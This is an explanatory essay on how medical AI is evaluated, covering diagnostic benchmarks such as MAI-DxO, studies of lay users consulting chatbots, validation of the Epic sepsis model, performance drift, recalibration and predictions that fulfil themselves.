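The strongest results come from MAI-DxO, a system that uses a language model to choose questions and tests and then make a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, reported that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors with reference materials were right in 36%. Doctors without them scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

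*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, built from 304 published cases, each several pages long. The doctor or AI system being tested first sees only the opening two or three sentences of a case, such as one about a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever and failing lungs. They can then ask about the patient's history, order a specific medical test, or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full article and reveals only what that question or medical test would have shown. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results.

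Doctors and models often asked for results that the article did not contain. At first the gatekeeper replied that these were not available, which hinted that the request was off track. The researchers therefore had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic, and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

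Another language model marked the final answers on a five-point scale. An answer counted as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis. Doctors also marked 112 of the answers. They disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they thought its mark was too strict, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain the high scores.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, the second picks tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the favourite. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for errors. The 2025 results, using OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, were:

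| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors (56 cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The MAI-DxO panel mainly saved money. In one case, a patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 flagged possible antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO generated a question about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, then confirmed the answer with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795.

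Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, and this still seems true of the 2026 version. That version did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the study's data indicate that much of the improvement came from stronger models, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. Of the 21 in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care and would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The researchers also barred all 21 from using search engines. Allowing reference materials in the 2026 study closed some of the gap, but far from all of it. Neither study included teams of specialists, who usually handle cases like these.

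### What learning from text changes

Small samples are much less of a problem for language models. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested four models on 40 rare diseases from China's official catalogue. ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each identified 36, and DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 27. Few hospitals could collect enough patients with any one of these diseases to train a classifier, but a language model can use published descriptions instead.

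Baydili and colleagues argue that such broad training still leaves users uncertain, but now about which texts the model learned from, how its developers adapted it to the task, and whether what it learned suits a particular clinic.

Language models lack local knowledge. In the Boston study of psychiatric patients, longer stays were associated with fewer readmissions at one hospital and more at another. Even a language model trained on every psychiatry textbook couldn't determine which pattern applies without the hospital's data. It is less likely than a locally trained model to treat one hospital's habits as a general rule, but it also can't use those habits to make better predictions there.

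### Cases the model may have seen before

Data leakage is harder to rule out for a model trained on a vast body of text. If the training data included an exam question and its answer, the model may get the question right from memory. Testers can check for this by changing a detail so that a different answer becomes correct, since a model that has memorised the question will tend to give the old one. They can also use cases published after the model's training data ended.

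Nori and colleagues used the second method, setting aside the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, and not running the system on them until they had finalised its design. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, which is good evidence that it did not succeed mainly by remembering cases. The result also suggests that the researchers had not tailored the system's instructions too closely to the cases they developed it on, a kind of overfitting that can happen even without retraining the model.

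The check can't rule out a smaller effect, because with 56 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 89%. It also has to be repeated for each new model, because cases too recent to be in o3's training data may be in GPT-5.5's.

### Changing the form of the question

A model can answer a question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. Researchers have examined this in triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of triage tests for chatbots, cites a study of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In written cases, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of problems that people could manage at home.

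*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined whether the way questions were asked contributed to such errors. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, they sent messages like those a patient might write, without test instructions or a list of options. Two language models then converted each free-text reply into one of four levels of urgency. The five models' average score was 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in the other.

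A difference of about six points is too small to dismiss the original findings, and this part of the study did not repeat the original cases exactly. The two models that converted the replies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among those tested, so some of the answers they interpreted were their own. They agreed on 94.7% of replies, which suggests the conversions were consistent but wouldn't reveal an error that both models made.

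Multiple-choice tests also penalise asking for more information, which may be the best response. If someone writes only that their stomach hurts, a good doctor asks where, for how long, and whether there are other symptoms. In some *CARE-Bench* cases, the correct response is therefore to ask for the missing information and give brief safety advice.

### Real emergency cases

Researchers can also test models on real patients' cases instead of cases written for teaching. A study in *Science* in spring 2026 did this with OpenAI's o1. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary from epocrates, reports that the model consistently outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases. It describes the model as especially promising early in a patient's care, when little information is available. Results on real cases are stronger evidence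 than scores on published puzzles, because nobody selected and polished the cases for teaching.

The model still worked only from text. As Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes, doctors also have to interpret images, sounds and the patient's behaviour. A clinician had already examined each patient and decided what to write down, so the model benefited from that clinician's judgement about what mattered.

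Another study from the same month found weaker performance in the early stages of diagnosis. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that leading models named the final diagnosis very accurately but were worse at listing the possible ones, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). The studies used different cases and scoring, which may explain the disagreement. A list of possibilities is harder to mark than a single diagnosis, because doctors can reasonably disagree about what belongs on it.

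### When members of the public ask the questions

In all these tests, someone who knew medicine had prepared the information. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people supply it. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in Britain, gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

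The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models did much better than people using them:

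| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

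Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, on average about 26 percentage points lower than when the models had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out important facts in 16. Users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

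Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

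Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that listed many possibilities had a better chance than a person who listed one. Scores for choosing the level of care do not have this problem, because each scenario had only one right answer. On that measure the models averaged 56.3%, about 12 points above the best group of users, a much smaller gap than the 60 points in naming conditions that press reports tend to emphasise.

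### Exams and simulated patients as substitutes

Testing chatbots on more than a thousand people is slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether faster tests would have predicted the results. They first gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

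They then had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, better than real people on both. They were also unnaturally consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients' results in a scenario only weakly predicted how often real people would choose the right level of care, and did not predict how often they would name a relevant condition.

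One reason for caution about MAI-DxO is that its gatekeeper answers any clear question precisely and in clinical language, whereas a frightened patient may misunderstand the question, forget a symptom or leave out something embarrassing. The gatekeeper was instructed to reveal such facts, so as soon as MAI-DxO asked, it disclosed that the man had drunk hand sanitiser.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a typical test and a real consultation the preformulation gap. Before a typical test begins, someone has already turned the patient's story into an orderly case, which is a large part of a doctor's work in a consultation. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plans, judges urgency when facts are missing, and leaves a useful summary for whoever takes over.

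### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) points out that companies have since replaced the models. Models have improved a lot. On the hard journal cases, for instance, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and the newer o3 scored 78.6%. A hospital or regulator that relies on a published test may therefore be judging a model that patients no longer use.

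Improving models' medical knowledge may not help the public much, because the older models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every scenario. Newer models could help by asking better questions and giving clearer advice. MAI-DxO shows that a model can choose its questions well when its instructions encourage it to.

A large study by Google suggests that such instructions also help real users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment, offered to 5,960 American adults, that compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured versions' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each person's health, and users of those versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.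 However, the study had no group without a chatbot, and feeling prepared is different from choosing the right care, so it does not settle whether newer models would overcome the problems that Bean and colleagues found.

The user's own knowledge matters too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model gave the correct diagnosis as their first choice 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Unlike many members of the public, the students probably knew which findings to mention and could recognise a sensible answer.

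Even doctors may benefit little from using a language model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. A model's score by itself is therefore a poor estimate of how well a doctor or patient will do with its help.

### What simulated cases can establish

Simulated cases are useful for comparing systems because every system gets the same patients and facts. They also let researchers test rare emergencies without putting anyone at risk. A system that misses obvious emergencies in clearly written cases is unlikely to be safe with real patients, so a bad result can be enough to reject it. A good result shows that the system has the knowledge to solve such cases when given accurate information.

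Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would raise false alarms in ordinary practice, because none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Where serious disease is rare, most alarms could be false, as with the sepsis score. High accuracy on hard cases doesn't rule this out, because it is measured only on seriously ill patients. The emergency department cases in the 2026 study are closer to ordinary practice, but a single accuracy figure still doesn't separate missed diseases from false alarms.

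The cost figures have similar limits. Nori and colleagues set the price of each visit at $300 and took test prices from one American health system. They did not count pain, risk or waiting time, so a system could look economical while ordering an invasive test that a patient would rather avoid.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the same patients independently. Real patients, who forget, misunderstand and change their stories, would replace the gatekeeper. But comparing assessments can't show whether patients recover sooner or avoid harm.

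## What happens when models are used in hospitals

When a hospital starts using a model, the model has to work from records that staff are still writing, and staff begin to act on its output. Tests on past records and simulated cases reproduce neither condition. A silent evaluation, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its scores, shows how the model handles unfinished records but not how staff respond to it.

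### Running a model silently

Engineers connect the model to the live record system and leave it unchanged during the test. They store every score with its time and, ideally, its inputs. After the patients have gone home, the team works out who had the outcome and when it began, and compares this with the stored scores. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a small example. For six months in 2024, a model at a children's hospital predicted how long each of 1,052 heart patients would stay, and the researchers checked its results month by month.

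Many of the faults that appear first are technical rather than medical. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 8:00 and the laboratory enters the result at 8:50, but the record lists 8:00 as the time of the test. In a test on past records, the model may use that result for its 8:00 prediction, but with a live patient the result isn't available until 8:50.

Some test results don't arrive in time for a model to use them. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2 of its sepsis model during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 10% to 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count available, so the model could not reliably warn about them.

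Changes in coding cause similar problems. If a laboratory renames a test, a model that looks for the old name will treat the result as missing. The effect depends on how the model handles missing data. When Dutta and colleagues ran the Epic model silently, they had it treat a patient with no oxygen entry as breathing ordinary air. That assumption is usually right, but it would make a patient look healthier than they are if a nurse had started oxygen and not yet recorded it.

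A hospital can also use a silent evaluation to estimate how much work the alerts would create. Dutta and colleagues ran one at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system from March to August 2024. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model had an AUROC of 0.89. At the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, it would have flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a positive predictive value of 11%. That is about 250 flagged patients a day, of whom about 29 had sepsis. The median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

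Dutta and colleagues then checked whether the warnings would have come before doctors suspected sepsis. The AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before doctors recognised sepsis, but the drop to 0.75 is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

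Because nobody sees the scores, a silent evaluation can't show whether nurses would ignore the alerts, or whether doctors would treat sepsis earlier or just give more unnecessary antibiotics. But the outcomes are a fair test of the model's predictions, because the model has not yet influenced anyone's care. The hospital loses this advantage as soon as the alerts go live.

### The first Epic sepsis model

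Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of the country's hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, so for many of them the model was already at hand. In 2021, researchers at the university published a test on 38,455 hospital stays there. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6 before sepsis began:

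| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 (some accounts put the lower end at 0.73).

Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have brought treatment forward for the other 183, or one for every 38 patients flagged in total.

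Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He said Epic had built the model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". He thought Epic had predicted the wrong thing, but had not made a mistake in its analysis.

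Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that a hospital does before using the model. It said the threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but doctors and nurses on the wards should have a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have found the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

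Hospitals do need to choose their own thresholds, but no threshold would have raised the AUROC. A higher one would have caused fewer false alarms but missed even more cases than the two thirds already missed. A threshold of 6 was also within the range Epic recommended.

### Alerts that come after the doctor

A later study at Michigan found a more basic weakness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 hospital stays and asked how well version 1 did when they counted only its earlier scores:

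| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, there was a sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already ordered them. The doctor would then learn nothing new from the alert.

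An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, but the method may partly explain the low result. Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score they reached before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of arriving, so their scores had little time to rise, whereas many patients without sepsis stayed for days and had longer to reach a high score. The drop from 0.87 is too large for this to explain fully, but the exact figure of 0.47 is often given too much weight.

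How well a model works also depends on which patients a hospital treats. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are also the hospitals where a good warning would help most.

### The second version

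Version 2 came out in 2022, and hospitals train it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits. Across health systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Version 2 therefore seems to find some patients before their doctors do, which version 1 mostly did not.

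The sepsis model still produces many false alarms, and the measured rate depends on whether patients or individual scores are counted. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger dozens of alerts. When each patient is counted once, 13% to 26% of those flagged at the researchers' threshold had sepsis. When each score is counted separately, one in every 21 to 35 alerts was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence the model for eight hours after each alert, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

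In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations had still not switched from version 1. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saved lives.

### TREWS and the response of doctors

Two studies of another sepsis model did examine how staff responded and how patients fared. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, prompts a doctor or other senior clinician to evaluate each alert and record whether they agree that the patient may have sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of its use at five hospitals. The system identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and agreed with 38% of the ones they evaluated.

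A companion paper, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS* (2022), focused on 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. These patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms, which corresponds to a fall from roughly 17.6% to 14.3%.

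This is much better evidence than an AUROC, and it suggests that getting clinicians to respond may matter as much as the model's accuracy. But the study compares patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they confirmed late or not at all. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, it doesn't directly show what would have happened without TREWS.

The two groups may also have differed in ways that the records don't capture. A clinician will quickly confirm an alert for a patient with a fever and an obvious infection, and may dismiss one for a patient with vague symptoms, who could be at more risk because the diagnosis is hard. Prompt confirmation may be a sign of a well-staffed ward, where patients do better for other reasons. Adjusting for severity does not remove either difference. (Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers also stood to earn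 money from the company that licensed the system.)

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening model checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. It had done about as well as specialists on stored images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the model at 11 clinics in Thailand.

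The nurses took the photographs between their other duties, often in rooms they could not darken enough for the patient's pupils to widen. The model was set to reject blurred or dark images, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses submitted in the first six months. Under the study's rules, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the readable part of the picture. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they did not want to send them on a needless journey. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

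A test that leaves out unreadable images would show none of this. Suppose 100 people have serious retinopathy, the photographs of 21 are unreadable, and the model detects 72 of the other 79. Its sensitivity is 91% if the researchers exclude the 21 people, and 72% if they count them as missed. If all 21 go to the specialist, the programme as a whole finds 93 of the 100, so the number it finds depends a good deal on whether patients can afford the trip.

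A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), found that the model could be accurate in Thai clinics. It screened 7,651 people at nine sites. The model's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same images, and specificity was about 95% for both. Nearly a third of the patients needed a referral because of disease, poor vision or an unreadable image. The two studies are compatible because the model read good photographs well, and the problems were in getting good photographs and in what happened to patients without them.

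### How performance drifts

A model that works well in its first month may work less well a year later. Drift is a change in a model's performance after a hospital starts using it. It has the same causes as the differences between hospitals described earlier, such as new kinds of patients, new treatments and new codes.

The number of alerts a model produces can change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from version 1 of the Epic sepsis model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first covid-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number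 of alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

Cancelled operations can't account for all of this. If the hospitals had sent home only patients without alerts, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed the same. Many of the new patients must have had high scores. The study did not examine whether the model had become less accurate. People with severe covid-19 were very ill, so some alerts may have been correct but useless to staff whose procedures were designed for bacterial infections.

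Other models have performed more consistently. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun et al., 2022) reports how models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury performed in live use at three German hospitals, each with models trained on its own records. The test period included most of the first half of 2021. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.942 in live use, compared with 0.948 on past records.

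That comparison is reassuring because the models performed about as well on live records as on past ones. The 0.942 figure has little practical value, though, because it is for predictions made on the day patients went home, which is too late to help them. For predictions made at the end of the first day in hospital, the average AUROC was 0.831, again about the same as on past records. Some individual results were worse on live records. For delirium at one hospital, the first-day AUROC fell from 0.853 on past records to 0.809 on live ones.

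The researchers had stored every request that the hospitals' systems sent to the models, so they could test a model from another hospital on the same patients without installing it. The average AUROC at discharge fell to 0.863. Any hospital that keeps such a log can compare a possible replacement with its current model on the same live data.

Several of the same researchers, most of whom work for Dedalus, the company that developed the models, then studied a longer period. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models on earlier years at two hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. The study simulated long-term use, and no staff saw the predictions. The AUROC did not change significantly for any of the three conditions, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Calibration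 shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change net benefit significantly.

The result may be a little too favourable. Mislabelling had changed the recorded rates of disease in some years, and the researchers chose their training and test years with this in mind. A hospital can't select years in this way when it uses a model. Even so, AUROC alone would have missed the change in calibration, as with the heart surgery model EuroSCORE.

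### Detecting drift

A hospital can spot some warning signs the same day by counting how often each input is missing, comparing the average score with last month's, and watching the number of alerts. These signs show that something has changed, but not whether the predictions have become worse. The hospital needs patient outcomes to judge that, which take days or months to arrive, and it needs enough of them to distinguish drift from chance variation.

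Suppose a model predicts 50 cases a month at a hospital and only 35 occur. If the model were perfectly calibrated, the monthly count would vary with a standard deviation of about 7, so 35 is about two standard deviations too low. A hospital that raises an alarm at two standard deviations will do so about one month in 20 even when nothing is wrong, which gives it a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With limits at three standard deviations, false alarms are rare, but 35 cases would not trigger an alarm. The hospital can solve this by adding up the months. After three months with 35 cases each, the total is 105 instead of the predicted 150, which is more than three and a half standard deviations too low.

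Dutta and colleagues had 5,832 sepsis cases in less than six months, enough to track the AUROC weekly, and they found no drift. A hospital with 40 cases a year would have too few for weekly tracking.

A team also has to decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends that hospitals suspend a model when necessary inputs are missing or its performance crosses a preset limit. Michigan was able to pause its sepsis alerts within weeks because someone there had the authority to do so.

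### Recalibrating and retraining

After an alarm, the team should first find the cause. If a laboratory has renamed a test, the team should repair the data connection, because adjusting the model to the broken data would create a new error as soon as someone fixed the connection.

If the data are sound and the patients have changed, the mildest remedy is recalibration. The team takes the log-odds of each old prediction and fits a logistic regression to recent outcomes:

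new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

Here *a* raises or lowers all the predictions and *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. Fixing *b* at 1 and estimating only *a* is safer when there are few recent cases. If the model predicted an average risk of 5% and 3.5% of patients had the outcome, *a* is roughly −0.37, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 7%. The AUROC stays the same as long as *b* is positive.

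Even this small change affects care. At a hospital that alerts at 10%, the patient in the example no longer triggers an alert. That is correct if the staff chose 10% because they wanted to check everyone with at least that risk. If they chose it to keep the number of alerts manageable, they need to choose a new threshold.

Retraining goes further and changes all the weights, so the model can learn new relations between the predictors and the outcome. It also brings back the risk of overfitting. If the team retrains on an unusual period, such as the first months of a pandemic, it may have to undo the change when the period ends.

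Recent data may also reflect the effects of earlier alerts. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had been sending version 1 alerts before they changed to version 2. If they trained version 2 on records from that time, the records came from patients whose care version 1 had already influenced.

### Successful alerts that look wrong

A model's predictions can alter the outcomes against which the hospital later checks them. Take a model that flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without any extra treatment, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the other 900. Staff now act on the alerts and prevent half of the 40 cases:

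| | Silent evaluation | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The model and the patients are the same, and 20 people are better off, but the model now scores worse on every measure. A hospital that monitors it in the usual way might switch it off.

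Retraining the model on the live data could do more harm, because it would learn that patients like the 100 have a risk of 20%. If the hospital alerts at 30%, these patients would no longer trigger an alert, staff would stop giving them extra care, and 40 of every 100 would again deteriorate. To avoid this, the team would have to estimate what each patient's risk would be without the extra care, which is difficult once nearly every flagged patient receives it.

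### Predictions that make themselves true

A poor prognosis can come true because it leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way while still ranking them well by risk. One of its examples is radiotherapy for cancer.

Suppose that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and that doctors have always given everyone radiotherapy. After a year, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second are alive. A model trained on these patients correctly predicts a 40% chance of survival for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow-growing ones. The hospital decides to stop giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, to spare them the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond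 best to radiotherapy, and without it only 20 of every 100 such patients survive the year.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after a year, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Alive after a year, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, and the model's AUROC has gone up. Its predictions were correct for patients who received radiotherapy, but the hospital mistakenly used them to judge who would benefit from it.

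A calibration check would reveal a problem here, because the model predicted that 60 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would die, and 80 did. But a team that mistook this for ordinary drift would recalibrate the model to predict 80%, and the model would then pass the check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it for treatment decisions, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Monitoring teams usually hope for stable calibration, but it can be a sign that the model is making no difference.

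A sepsis alert can also be counted as correct because of how doctors respond to it. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them for a patient who would otherwise not have met the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for version 2, whose alerts were live, but they point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version came in. This makes a large effect less likely, although the rate could have stayed the same if doctors ordered more cultures for flagged patients and fewer for others.

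### What observation cannot settle

A hospital might compare its patients before and after it switched on a model's alerts to find out whether the model helps. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the Epic model improves outcomes, and it used this kind of comparison. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced alerts from version 1.

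They doubt the result, partly because staff who are looking out for sepsis also diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients in a year, of whom 20 die. The next year, with alerts on, it has 100 similar patients and 20 deaths, but staff also record sepsis in 50 people with mild infections, of whom 2 die. The hospital had 50 such people the year before as well, of whom 2 died, but recorded them under another diagnosis. Mortality from sepsis falls from 20% to 14.7%, and the odds of death fall by 31%, although the same number of people died in both years.

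Counting deaths among all patients, whatever their diagnosis, would avoid this error but not others. A hospital often introduces a model as part of a campaign that includes training and new staff, either of which could explain an improvement. It may also start the campaign after an unusually bad year, when results would probably have improved anyway.

Much of the evidence on sepsis alerts comes from studies that compare the periods before and after a change, without a separate comparison group. A review by AHRQ, the US government's health care quality research agency, found only 8 individual studies of sepsis prediction and recognition that it could review in full, alongside 7 systematic reviews. It summarised another 36 studies only briefly because they used this before-and-after design.

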